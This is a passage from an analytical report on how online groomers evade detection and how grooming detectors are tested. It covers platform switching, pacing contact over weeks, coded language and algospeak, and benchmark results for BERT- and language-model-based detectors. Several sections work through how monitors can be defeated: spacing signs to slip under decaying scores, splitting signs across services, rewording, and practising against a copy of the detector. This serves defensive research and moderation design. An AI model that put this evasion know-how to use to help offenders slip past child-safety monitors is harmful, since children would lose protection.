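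*The Landscape of Sexual Harm* examined 55 sexual offence cases in the gaming and streaming community and recorded every online platform involved. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, appeared in 59% of the cases involving children. Twitch, a streaming site, appeared in 32%, and Twitter, Snapchat and Skype in 27% each. The child cases averaged about two listed platforms each. Offenders met most of the children on Discord or Twitch, so the messaging and video services probably came later. But there were only about 20 child cases, and using a second service doesn't prove that an offender was trying to avoid notice on the first.

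The British police record far more cases but know less about each. *We're urging tech giants to act*, from the children's charity NSPCC, gives figures for the offence of sexual communication with a child in 2024/25. An earlier NSPCC release and the BBC's *Snapchat most-used app for grooming, says NSPCC* give the figures for the year before. Rowe's *Children ‘failed’ by tech firms as child sex abuse image offences rise* reports the charity's count of image offences, which are a different crime but show a similar pattern.

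| | Grooming, 2023/24 | Grooming, 2024/25 | Images, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences recorded | 7,062 | 7,263 | 36,829 |
| Platform known | 1,824 (26%) | 2,111 (29%) | 10,811 (29%) |
| Snapchat, where known | 48% | 40% | 43% |
| WhatsApp, where known | not given | 9% | 7% |

Among grooming offences where the platform was known, Snapchat's share fell by eight percentage points in a year, mainly because police identified the platform in more cases. The number of Snapchat offences hardly changed, going from about 880 to about 840, so the fall does little to show that groomers were leaving for somewhere safer. Police recorded no platform for seven offences in ten, so a real shift could easily go unnoticed.

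None of these figures shows how often conversations move between services. A conversation that began in a game and ended on Snapchat may appear under either service, or under neither. The figures also depend on what companies can see. Newsbomb's Greek report *«Το διαδίκτυο δεν είναι ασφαλές για τα παιδιά»* covers a warning by Graeme Biggar, head of Britain's National Crime Agency, who links encrypted messaging on Facebook to a fall of about 50% in reports of child sexual abuse there. The abuse itself is unlikely to have fallen by half. If groomers moved children to encrypted services, the platform figures might show fewer offences rather than an increase elsewhere.

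### Hiding, or going where the children are

People who describe off-platforming usually assume, with more confidence than the evidence supports, that the motive is to avoid detection. Some of the men Wefers and colleagues interviewed changed services because they wanted a webcam or because the first service didn't let them exchange images. In one of Kinzel's transcripts, the groomer and the decoy swap email addresses while sending each other photographs. Kinzel suggests only that groomers "might" also have wanted to make their conversations harder to trace.

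Groomers need children to talk to, which also explains their choice of service. Snapchat leads in all three columns of the table and in the wider police figures for 2024 in Coast FM's *Worst social media app for child abuse offences revealed* (2025). It accounts for 11,912 of the 51,672 online child sexual abuse and exploitation offences, compared with 1,870 on WhatsApp. Rob Jones, a director general at the National Crime Agency, says in The Independent's *Online child abuse reaches critical level with 1,000 arrests monthly* that the problem is on "mainstream platforms", not in dark corners of the internet. He adds that offenders coordinate on the dark web but use the open web to find children.

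This doesn't rule out evasion, because police would record mostly cases on popular, well-watched services even if many groomers were hiding elsewhere. A groomer may also go to a service because the child already uses it and be glad that nobody reads the messages.

In either case, the monitor can no longer see the conversation, but what a company can do depends on the reason for leaving. A man who leaves to exchange pictures might stay on a service that allowed and checked them. One who leaves to escape the checks would go anyway, and the next service would have no information about him unless the two companies shared alerts.

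Some signs appear before any move. Several of the interviewed men sent short greetings to many users and carried on with whoever answered. The NSPCC wants companies to look for adults who repeatedly contact many children, using records of who contacts whom and when. Encryption doesn't hide those records from the company that keeps them. A groomer could avoid this sign by writing to fewer children, but he would get fewer replies, just as a spy recruiter would if he sent fewer job offers.

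### Fast and slow

Testing whether groomers pace their contact to avoid alerts requires knowing how long grooming normally takes, and researchers have measured that in very different ways.

| Source | What it measured | Shortest | Typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeProtect | First message to a high-risk grooming conversation | 19 seconds | 45 minutes (average) | not given |
| Kinzel | Total time spent chatting with a decoy | 17 minutes | half under 400 minutes | 10,597 minutes |
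| Kinzel | First contact to arranged meeting | 1 day | 25 days (average) | 472 days |
| *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* | Start to end of chat with a child | 1 day | 16 days (median) | 174 days |

WeProtect's figures come from Crisp, a risk intelligence company now called Resolver, and apply only to social gaming. They measure how soon a conversation became high-risk, not how long it lasted. WeProtect doesn't say how many conversations Crisp examined or how it decided that one had become high-risk, so the 19 seconds may be a single extreme case. The average of 45 minutes is more useful, though a few very slow cases or many immediate ones could skew it.

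The two rows from Kinzel show why minutes and days are both needed. A man who chats for 400 minutes over 25 days averages 16 minutes a day, so a rule that examines each day separately would cover very little chat at a time. But he may have kept the sessions short because he had a job and the supposed child had school, rather than to avoid a monitor. Kinzel's count of days also ends at the arranged meeting, where volunteers were waiting. If a decoy agreed to meet sooner than a child would, that may have made grooming look faster than it is.

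Kinzel divided the conversations at 300 minutes. To get that figure, Kinzel multiplied the 11 to 14 minutes a day that American teenagers spent on instant messaging in 2009 by the average of 25 days and rounded the result, so it doesn't reflect a natural break in the data. Groomers with shorter conversations used more words about addresses, phone numbers, photographs and meetings, while those with longer ones wrote more about affection and missing the child.

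In this comparison, the slower groomers didn't talk more about risk than the quicker ones, as we would expect if they were slow because they were careful. The only word connected with assessing risk that clearly separated the two groups was "older", and the quicker men used it more. This is a weak test, because a man who asks once whether a parent is at home will seem less concerned about it the longer he chats about other things.

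The Australian logs give the idea of deliberate pacing more support. The researchers used the men's tactics to sort them into three types:

- Twenty "impetuous" men averaged about three chat sessions and showed little concern about the law.
- Thirteen "opportunistic" men averaged seven sessions and showed some concern.
- Five "devious" men averaged 13 sessions, insisted on secrecy and were the most aware of the legal consequences.

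So awareness of the law rose with the number of sessions, but this doesn't show that the devious men took longer in order to look harmless. They used the most intense sexual descriptions of any group and became aggressive when the child refused, behavior likely to trigger an alert. They also made elaborate plans to meet, and arranging a meeting takes longer than requesting a picture. Someone who chats 13 times also has more opportunities to mention the law. With only five men in the group, one or two unusual cases could have shaped the result.

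More than half of the sample were in the fastest group. Kinzel cites another study of 100 chat logs in which 35% of the groomers brought up sex within the first 20 lines. Many offenders evidently don't pace themselves, perhaps because, like most of the men interviewed, they aren't thinking about detection.

Fast groomers are probably easier to catch, so the Australian sample may overstate how common they are among all offenders. If police catch them twice as often as other groomers (an invented figure), they would still make up 36% of all offenders, compared with 53% of the sample. They also pose a different problem for monitoring, because a moderator has to receive an alert and respond before the harm is done. If conversations become dangerous after 45 minutes on average, a moderator who reviews alerts the next day will be too late for most of them.

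### A published list or ordinary caution?

None of these studies isolates the effect of a published list. To do that, researchers would have to compare groomers who had read a list with similar men who hadn't, or conversations from before and after the list was published. The Perverted Justice archive can't be used for the second comparison with O'Connell's stages, because they were published in 2003 and the archive's first transcripts date from 2004. The interview accounts that Wefers and colleagues published don't mention anyone who had studied the signs of grooming and changed his behaviour to avoid them.

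The Australian researchers point to technology to explain the disorder in the conversations, since a man can now ask for images without first building a relationship. It is unlikely that the men skipped the published stages to avoid matching them, because they cut short the friendly talk, which looks innocent, and kept the explicit talk, which is the easiest sign to spot. Anyone trying to avoid the listed signs would have done the reverse.

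Fear of being caught can also explain most of the caution in these records, whether or not the groomers had read a list of warning signs. An adult who approaches a child for sex knows that it is a crime and that parents and police would stop him, so he has reason to lie about his name and ask who else is at home even if he has never heard of grooming stages. Groomers were already making risk checks before O'Connell described them in 2003.

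A minority of groomers may still study the lists and benefit from them. Those groomers would be the least likely to appear in convictions, police chat logs or a charity's interviews, so their absence from those sources is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

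## Platform studies: coded language after words are banned

When a social media company bans a word, users who search for it soon find out, and older posts show how people wrote before. Researchers can therefore make the before-and-after comparison that is missing for lists of grooming signs. The best-studied case involves people with eating disorders, not criminals. In about April 2012, Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. (A hashtag is a label that users add to a post so that strangers interested in the same subject can find it.)

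### Seventeen hashtags and 672 variants

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) analysed about 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) explains how the team gathered the posts and extends the analysis.

The researchers couldn't search for the banned hashtags directly, so they started from nine related ones that still worked, collected posts for 30 days and noted which other hashtags were most popular. They used 72 of these to gather a larger collection, leaving out posts about recovery and ambiguous hashtags such as "fat". Among the 200 most popular hashtags in the larger collection, they found 17 that Instagram had restricted. They then searched for similar spellings and checked the matches by hand. The 17 hashtags had 672 variants, or about 40 each.

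Stewart and colleagues counted how many letters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the original into each variant. "Anarexia" is one change away from "anorexia". Variants one change away became no more common over time, while those four changes away became much more common.

These counts overstate how much people were evading the ban. The three most common variants with one change include "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which people would presumably have used anyway. Variants with one change appear in 41% of the posts, so this could affect much of the total. Two of the three most common variants with four changes are versions of the same hashtag, so some of that group's growth may reflect that hashtag's popularity.

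### What the ban did and didn't cause

Unusual spellings could have spread on Instagram as a fashion even without a ban, so Stewart and colleagues looked at the same hashtags on Twitter, which had not restricted them.

| | Instagram | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one variant | 51.9% | 15.0% |
| Change in that share after April 2012 | 13.1 percentage points | 3.4 points, not significant |

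The Twitter sample has only 4,043 tweets and starts in January 2012, three months before the ban, so it could by chance miss a rise of up to seven or eight points. Even that would be well short of the rise on Instagram. The ban very probably caused much of the respelling. However, the team collected the Instagram posts in late 2014, so any posts deleted earlier are missing. If Instagram had deleted more posts with the original spellings, the surviving posts would exaggerate the shift.

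The effect on engagement is less clear. Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with variants got more likes and comments, but this may be because popular members were more likely to use variants. To account for this, Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same member. They found that each additional changed letter was associated with only about 1% more likes and no more comments.

Newcomers used the most extreme spellings, and members moved back towards standard ones the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some newcomers may have been banned members who had opened new accounts and were trying to avoid another ban. That would be practice with feedback, but the data don't show which newcomers were returning members.

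Georgia Tech's press release about the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), says in its headline that banning words "makes it worse". It reports that posts with variant spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community. But the people most committed to the community may have been the most willing to learn new spellings, while others gave up and left. The study followed hashtags, so it can't show how many people left or whether they were better off.

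*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) suggests the opposite. It compared eating disorder discussions on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed toxic groups to form and amplify pro-anorexia messages. But the three services also attract different users, so this comparison can't establish the effect of moderation either. The Instagram ban changed how people spelled their hashtags, but nobody has shown whether it increased or reduced the harm.

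Chancellor suggested leaving the hashtags searchable and showing anyone who selected them links to organisations that offer help. Users would then have less reason to change the spelling, and the company could still see who was using the hashtags.

*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users eventually went beyond respelling hashtags and began to avoid hashtags and other written clues altogether. Word searches can't find such posts, whether run by a monitor or by a stranger looking for the community. Users lose almost nothing by respelling a hashtag, but dropping it defeats part of its purpose, so hashtag use is closer to an indicator that people can't avoid without giving something up.

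### Avoiding words that no rule forbids

Instagram users could test whether a hashtag worked by searching for it, but TikTok users often have to guess. Many try to get past automatic moderation with "algospeak", which is the use of substitute words or spellings such as "le$bean" for "lesbian". *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) found that creators used it for harmless subjects that TikTok seemed not to want.

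The same three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. Many had learned by posting videos and seeing which ones TikTok removed or showed to fewer people. Most concluded that the software searched written text for keywords, and at least one suspected a secret list of unapproved words. A creator who made educational videos about sexual assault believed that TikTok had removed one of them for bullying because it contained the word "harassment". Another disguised the word "white" even when talking about the colour. Some whispered words they thought the software might detect in speech.

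The creators couldn't see why TikTok had removed a video, so some of these precautions may have been pointless. One creator was surprised that others disguised the word "abortion" and doubted that TikTok was checking for it. The interviews show that a filter can change the language of people who are breaking no rule, but not how common algospeak is, because the researchers recruited people who already used it. Klug and colleagues found that changing their language often made it harder for creators to produce good videos.

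When harmless users disguise their words, disguise becomes less useful as a warning sign. Rogov hoped to hide GRU officers in the same way, by having genuine Soviet staff behave more like the officers. But a clumsy filter can have this effect without anyone planning it.

### The other person has to understand

A code works only if its recipient can understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tested how much disguise makes a message unreadable to its audience as well as to software. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, such as a claim that masks deprive the brain of oxygen. A researcher then created 700 messages by disguising one to five of the most important words in each sentence in seven different ways.

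Seven language models first judged whether each message was misinformation and then tried to recover the original words. Detection fell significantly as disguise increased in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and type of disguise, and understanding usually fell too. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word only 40% of the time when the researchers replaced a single word with an unfamiliar code word. It failed to understand most code words before it began missing most of the misinformation. Mild misspellings remained readable but did little to prevent detection.

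Fillies and colleagues use the term "Majority Understandable Modulation" threshold for the point at which most of the audience can no longer understand a disguised message. The threshold depends on shared knowledge, so a group that has used a code for months can disguise its messages far more than a stranger could follow.

The experiment doesn't show where the threshold lies for people, because it used language models as readers. Friends who know each other's jokes would probably do better than a model that sees one sentence without context. The test also required the model to recover the words almost exactly, whereas a human reader often needs only the gist.

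The principle still matters for spies and groomers. Members of an established group can agree on a code once and use it in every later message. A groomer who contacts a child he has never met shares no code with her. He can use slang she already knows, but many other people know it too, including those who build monitors. Otherwise he must explain the code in a message that a monitor might read.

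A groomer's risk of being detected while teaching a code grows with the number of children he approaches. Suppose a monitor notices one in ten attempts to teach a code. A group that agrees on a code once has a 10% chance of triggering an alert. A groomer who teaches it separately to 20 children has an 88% chance of triggering at least one. Moving to a service that nobody monitors avoids this problem, but the request to move has to be clear enough for the child to follow.

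Established groups face a similar difficulty when they admit newcomers. The offenders in Marsh-Rossney's chat logs suspected that police had infiltrated their groups. If so, explaining a code to a new member could have revealed it to an undercover officer.

A cover story avoids this limit because the target isn't supposed to understand the real purpose. A spy recruiter can offer a consulting job without teaching the target any code, but he eventually has to ask for something that isn't public, and the target must understand the request to fulfil it. A groomer can likewise hide his purpose behind friendly talk for a while, but not when he asks for a sexual image. Coded language is therefore least useful to them for these requests, which are the most incriminating part of the conversation.

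### Finding a code word from its surroundings

The words around a code word can help both newcomers and software work out its meaning. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) developed an early method based on this idea in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. They argued that banning euphemisms one at a time is hopeless, because many are ordinary words and a group can always invent another. A filter that blocked "pot" to stop talk of marijuana would also block soup recipes that use the word.

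The method starts with plain words for a forbidden subject, such as the names of drugs. It finds sentences containing those words, hides the words and uses a language model to predict what could fill the gaps. The software discards sentences where the missing word could be nearly anything, such as "Could we in the future see ___ shampoo?" It keeps more informative ones, such as "This 22 year old former ___ addict", where the missing word is almost certainly a drug, and uses them to produce a list of possible euphemisms. A second program then tries to work out what each one means, for example that "pot" stands for marijuana.

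At best, eight or nine of the method's top 20 suggestions were correct (40–45%). That would be far too inaccurate for removing posts automatically, but a moderator could check 20 words in a few minutes. The true accuracy is slightly higher, because some suggestions counted as wrong were real euphemisms missing from the researchers' answer list.

The method needs many sentences about the forbidden subject, so it suits large forums. Two people with a private code may never write enough for the software to learn from. A code that spreads through a big community is easier for members to learn, but it also gives the software more examples.

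### What current language models catch

Newer language models can judge a single message without first studying a whole forum. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets about opioids. One difficulty was that words like "smack" can mean heroin or a slap. On tweets containing "smack", the models scored between 0.54 and 0.86 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, while the best word list scored 0.009.

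The researchers also tested slang that the models could not have seen. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, and replaced the slang term in each with the name of a Pokémon character. On average, the models found only 59% of the opioid tweets, but 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids.

That 98% depends on half of the test tweets being about opioids. With that split, it implies that the models wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the other tweets. If only one tweet in 1,000 were about opioids, a million tweets would include 1,000 about opioids. The models would find 587 of those and wrongly flag about 11,000 others, so only one alert in 20 would be correct. The 1% estimate comes from about one mistake in 80 tweets, so the real rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

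Carpenter and colleagues disguised only the slang term in each tweet. Disguising the surrounding words too would give the models fewer clues, but Fillies and colleagues' results suggest it would also risk making the message unclear to its readers.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) studied coded language that social media users had written themselves. Two trained annotators marked every coded expression in 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, another social network, nearly all from late 2025 or spring 2026. About 45% of the posts contained at least one, a high share because the researchers had looked for posts likely to contain them. The researchers gave three language models a guide to 11 ways of hiding meaning and asked them to find the coded expressions. The first two columns below are calculated from the study's published averages.

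| Model | Coded posts missed | Ordinary posts flagged | Coded expressions missed | Accuracy on Chinese reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 10% | 38% | 70% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 14% | 34% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 27% | 10% | 41% | 63% |

The last column comes from 800 Google Maps reviews in Chinese. About half of them used coded language, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The guide was developed mainly from English posts and was not adapted for these reviews.

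These were the models' best results. Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four older guides that covered fewer kinds of disguise. On the English posts, two of the four made all three models slightly less accurate than they were with no guide. The models may have overlooked anything that wasn't on an incomplete list. But every guide helped on the Chinese reviews, so a partial list isn't always worse than none.

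Detecting every coded expression would still not identify the harmful ones. The annotators marked coded language regardless of purpose, so a teenager avoiding the word "suicide" while asking for help would count the same as a drug dealer. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend their guide only for initial screening, with a separate model or a person judging intent and possible harm. That judgement is difficult to make from a single post, and grooming-detection software has to assess a whole conversation.

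## Software tests: grooming detectors facing slow, split or reworded conversations

Researchers have built many programs to detect grooming but have tested nearly all of them on transcripts from a single source. The contents of those transcripts limit what the tests can show about groomers who go slowly, switch services or choose their words carefully.

### The PAN 2012 benchmark

PAN is a series of competitions in analysing digital text. Its *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* gave entrants a large collection of chat logs and asked them to name the offenders, then pick out the lines that best showed the offenders' conduct. The training data contained 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, of whom 142 (0.15%) were offenders, according to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, one team's account of its entry.

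According to Vogt, Leser and Akbik's *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (2021), all the grooming conversations came from Perverted Justice, whose adult volunteers posed as children. The ordinary chat, which included sexual talk between consenting adults, came from public chat rooms and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers. The organisers split each conversation wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and left out any piece longer than 150 messages.

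PAN ranked the entries by a score that combined precision (the share of accused users who were offenders) with recall (the share of offenders the program named), giving precision more weight. A perfect score was 1, and the best of 16 teams scored 0.935 for naming offenders. Picking out the incriminating lines was much harder, and the best score was 0.476, on a version of the scale that favours recall. The team that won the first task scored 0.0002 on the second, so a program can evidently be good at naming offenders without giving a moderator much idea of which lines to read.

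The high scores may also partly reflect differences between websites. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, point out that nobody had removed the websites' quirks from the data. All the grooming came from one source and all the ordinary chat from others, so a program could do well partly by recognising the source. It would then fail on a real service, whether or not groomers tried to evade it.

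### Who is missing from the transcripts

Lykousas and Patsakis write that the archive contains hardly any impatient groomers. The volunteers were adults, so they couldn't appear on a webcam or send pictures of themselves. Men who wanted these things right away gave up and tried someone else, which left mostly men who were willing to keep talking.

However, the volunteers probably hurried some of those men. Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* that the volunteers often tried to get the men to be sexually explicit and to arrange a meeting.

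The transcripts that Vogt and colleagues used fit this account. The median conversation ran to 1,055 messages, but those with labelled messages typically contained about 20 grooming messages by message 90. A program trained on these transcripts therefore has few examples of groomers who write nothing suspicious in the first thousand messages.

Vogt and colleagues knew of only one study that had used grooming chats with real children. Those chats came from the online game MovieStarPlanet and aren't public.

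### Deciding when to warn

The PAN 2012 collection consists of short pieces of conversation in no particular order, so it can't be used to test a program on slow grooming. Vogt and colleagues therefore built a new collection, PANC, from 497 complete Perverted Justice conversations and 29,331 pieces of ordinary chat from PAN 2012. They also changed the task so that the program reads a conversation from the start and decides after each message whether to warn. It is not allowed to declare a conversation safe while more messages could arrive.

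A program could be very accurate by waiting until the man proposes a meeting, but that might be too late to protect the child. Vogt and colleagues used a measure that penalises delay. It starts from F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A warning at message *l* then incurs

penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1))),

where *p* sets how fast the penalty grows. They chose *p* so that the penalty reaches one half at message 90.

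| Warning comes at message | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.84 |
| 1,055 | over 0.99 |

A program's speed is 1 minus the median penalty for the grooming conversations it caught. The final score, latency-weighted F1, is F1 multiplied by speed.

Their program used BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge the latest 50 messages at a time. It warned once five of its last ten judgements were positive. The best version typically warned after 18 messages. It had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.96 and a latency-weighted F1 of 0.81.

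A minority of slow groomers has almost no effect on this measure, because it uses the median. If the slowest 49% of correct warnings had each come a thousand messages later, the score would have been the same.

### Warnings that came too soon

The typical warning came after 18 messages, when the typical conversation had barely become suspicious. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, checked what such a program was reacting to. They used 69 test conversations in which earlier researchers had labelled individual messages by stage, and counted a warning as correct only if it came at a message where the man was introducing sexual topics or working towards a meeting.

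An and colleagues retrained the earlier program and compared it with their own, SCoRL. Training rewarded SCoRL for warning quickly at a risky message and penalized it for warning at a harmless one. The counts in this table are calculated from their published rates.

| | Vogt and colleagues' program, retrained | SCoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming conversations flagged, of 69 | 69 | 68 |
| Flagged at a risky message | 15 | 59 |
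| Ordinary chats flagged, of 11,733 | 252 | 56 |
| Latency-weighted F1 | 0.062 | 0.365 |

The older program flagged every grooming conversation, but usually at a message with nothing risky in it. It may have detected something subtle, or it may have recognised the style of a Perverted Justice transcript, the shortcut that Lykousas and Patsakis worried about. Vogt and colleagues had found that one version of their program flagged passages that could have come from a chat between lovers.

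The older program's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was only 21% (69 of 321), even counting every warning in a grooming conversation as correct. Vogt and colleagues had reported 82%. Precision fell mainly because grooming was rarer in the new test, not because the program had become much worse. Ordinary pieces outnumbered grooming ones by 170 to one, compared with eight to one in the original test. The program wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary chats, which would give a precision of roughly 84% at the original ratio. On a real service, ordinary pieces would outnumber grooming ones by far more than 170 to one.

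SCoRL makes fewer mistakes partly because it treats the exchange of personal information as safe. This is reasonable, since ordinary friends do it constantly, but it means the program is designed not to give warnings during the friendly phase. A patient groomer could prolong that phase without triggering one.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested how reducing false alarms affects detection. They trained a detector across simulated users' devices, a method that would let a company improve it without collecting anyone's messages. The detector wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary conversations and had a latency-weighted F1 of 0.64. (The teams set the delay penalty in different ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable.) When the researchers adjusted it to wrongly flag only 1%, its recall fell from 85% to 78% and its warnings came later. At that setting, if one conversation in 10,000 were grooming,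 only about one warning in 130 would be correct.

### The same signs, spread over weeks

None of these teams tested the same grooming conversation at different speeds, but an example with invented scores shows what would matter. Suppose a groomer shows six signs worth one point each, and a monitor warns at four points. One version of the monitor resets to zero every Monday, and another keeps counting across the whole history. Ordinary friends also show a sign by accident, on average once every ten weeks.

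| Conversation | Weekly total | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Six signs in two days of one week | Warns at the fourth sign | Warns at the fourth sign |
| One sign a week for six weeks | Never warns | Warns in week four |
| Ordinary friends, over a year | Flags about 1 pair in 5,000 | Flags about 3 pairs in 4 |

A monitor that counts the whole history catches the slow groomer, but it eventually flags most lasting friendships too. A compromise is to halve the value of each sign every four weeks. The slow groomer then reaches four points at his sixth sign, two weeks later than with the whole history. The ordinary friends average about 0.6 points, so the monitor would rarely flag them. But a groomer who shows one sign every two weeks never gets above 3.4 points.

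A patient enough groomer can therefore evade any monitor that eventually stops counting old signs by waiting between them. But at one sign every two weeks, his six signs take ten weeks, and in that time the child may lose interest or tell someone, even if the monitor never flags him.

The program that Vogt and colleagues built uses its last ten classifications, which together cover only 59 messages, however long those took to send. A groomer therefore gains nothing against it by writing less often. He might gain something by surrounding the same signs with a lot of harmless talk, but he would have to keep up that talk. Vogt and colleagues warned that groomers could exploit a long harmless opening if a program was allowed to stop monitoring once a chat seemed safe, so theirs never stops. They didn't test whether such an opening would also help against a program that keeps monitoring.

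The existing data can't show how many false alarms a longer memory would cause, because the ordinary chats are too short. In the test by An and colleagues, they averaged 36 messages, compared with 2,050 for the grooming conversations. A detector that ignored the text and had a 0.1% chance of warning after each message would flag 87% of conversations of the longer length and 4% of the shorter. It could look good on any measure that counts a warning anywhere in a grooming conversation as a success. The real programs are much better at finding risky messages, but these tests can't show whether they would flag two friends who have chatted every day for three years.

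### What each company sees

A groomer can also hide signs by moving between services. Suppose the groomer in the example shows two signs in a game, two in a chat app and two in a private messaging service. Each company's monitor gives him only two points, even if it keeps the whole history from its own service, so none of them issues a warning, although his total is six.

Sharing alerts wouldn't help, because no service has raised one. The companies would have to share scores too low to trigger an alert, but in the example 97% of ordinary friends also collect at least two points in a year. The companies would also have to work out which accounts on the different services belong to the same two people. None of the tests described here measured how well a detector works when a conversation moves to another service.

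Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman write in *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful* that offenders move when one place becomes risky. As enforcement improved on ordinary websites, child sexual abuse activity moved to file-sharing networks and then to hidden services. This pattern fits men trading images better than it fits groomers, because groomers can move only to places where a child will follow.

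### What an offender can and can't control

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) considers what companies could still do without reading messages on their own servers. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson worked for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but they weren't setting out government policy.

Companies can still see how accounts behave. Levy and Robinson describe a new account that contacts many accounts that seem to belong to children and is often rejected. This may be the start of grooming, but it could equally be spam. Closing such accounts quickly might prevent harm, but offenders are persistent. Levy and Robinson considered software that uses only account behaviour "severely limited" against most kinds of online child abuse, and doubted that police could act on a suspicion with no content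 to support it.

An informed groomer could make his account look less like the published example by using it normally for a long time and approaching few children. That would make this sign fairly hard to avoid, because he has to put in the time before he gets anything from the account, and one child's report would waste all of it. But the sign is of little use against someone willing to spend that time and take that risk.

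Levy and Robinson also suggest running a language model on the child's own device. It would read the messages, warn the child if the conversation seemed to be heading somewhere dangerous, and encourage the child to report it. They argue that two offenders trading images can both install altered apps with the detection switched off. A groomer can alter his own app, but the child is very unlikely to have an altered one.

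This protects well against tampering, and it works on an encrypted service because the child's device has to decrypt the messages anyway. It doesn't stop a groomer from changing what he writes. If the model is part of one app, he can also ask the child to switch to another, although a model that detects that request can warn the child before the move.

### Rewording the messages

Groomers already alter words to get past filters. Lykousas and Patsakis studied chats that moderation had missed on LiveMe, a live-streaming service where viewers can send broadcasters gifts, and found altered spellings and emojis in place of words. They also found that users interacted differently, including through gifts, in chats with grooming than in other chats. Language models can often interpret such altered wording, as the tests on opioid slang showed.

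Vogt and colleagues thought BERT could recognise innuendo better than earlier grooming detectors, which ignored a word's context. When they gave the programs only the first 10% of each piece of chat, their best version had an F1 of 0.79, against 0.71 for the best earlier method. That fits their explanation, but they didn't reword any messages to check it. An and colleagues used a similar model from 2019, so neither study shows how well the language models of 2026 would cope.

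A test from a related field, the detection of social media bots, gives some idea of how rewording might affect grooming detectors. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared a program that analyses what bots post with one that analyses how they behave. Each program's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person, so guessing scores 0.5. Rewriting every bot's posts to look more human reduced the text program's score from 0.842 to 0.785, while the behaviour program's score stayed at 0.981.

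The comparison unfairly favoured monitoring behaviour, because only the bots' text was changed. None of the behaviour program's features depended on the text, so its score couldn't have changed. The rewriting was also mild, altering only links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. A fairer test would let the bots' operators change either the text or the behaviour, and would measure how much each change hampered them.

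### Nobody was trying to get past the software

None of these tests used people who knew what the detector looked for and wanted to evade it. The men in the Perverted Justice transcripts were trying to fool a person they took for a child, and most of the programs didn't exist when the men wrote their messages. A high score shows that a program can catch groomers who aren't trying to evade it.

Vogt and colleagues considered an offender who had his own copy of the detector. He could practise safely and get quick feedback by checking how it rated a conversation and adjusting his wording before the child read anything. They recommended that companies not release their detectors separately or show users a conversation's risk level. This advice is hard to follow when detection runs on children's devices, because an offender can install the same app, pose as a child and see the same warnings a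 child would see.

Companies that run their own detectors have far more data than these researchers, and some have human moderators check the results. Their systems may do better against an informed groomer, but outsiders can't tell. According to Rashid and colleagues, nobody has independently and publicly evaluated the industry's automated tools for protecting children online.

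## Policy records: publishing indicator lists or keeping them secret

Companies mostly keep their grooming detectors private, whereas the US Department of Defense prints its list of espionage warning signs as a handout. This is largely because the companies use software, which can work from a secret list, while the Department relies on employees to report what they see. Employees can't report a sign they have never heard of, and a list that millions of them learn won't stay secret for long.

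### Why agencies publish

In January 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at American companies with access to classified work, published a report on foreign attempts to obtain those companies' technology. The most common method companies reported was submitting a résumé, at 28% of attempts. Approaches to experts, such as offers of paid consulting, made up 21%, and the use of business partnerships and supplier relationships accounted for 16%.

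These approaches look like ordinary business, and a firewall can't distinguish a foreign agent's job application from anyone else's. DCSA therefore wants the people who read applications to notice anything odd. It launched an awareness campaign with the report and urged employees to file suspicious contact reports. Someone who learns the signs can also turn down an offer without reporting it, and a count of reports would miss that benefit.

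Lisenbee, an Air Force officer, wanted his article about recruitment on LinkedIn sent to every office that helps people leave the military. Yet he declined "for security reasons" to say how many suspicious offers federal investigators were looking into, or how fast approaches were increasing. Publishing the signs and withholding the results makes some sense, because a foreign service can guess most of the signs but may not know how often its approaches are discovered. But without the results, readers can't judge whether the warnings work.

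### Counting reports

American contractors file tens of thousands of suspicious contact reports a year. The figures below come from Lisenbee, the news sites FedScoop and HSToday, and the military news service DVIDS. The Defense Security Service collected the reports in the first row, before DCSA existed.

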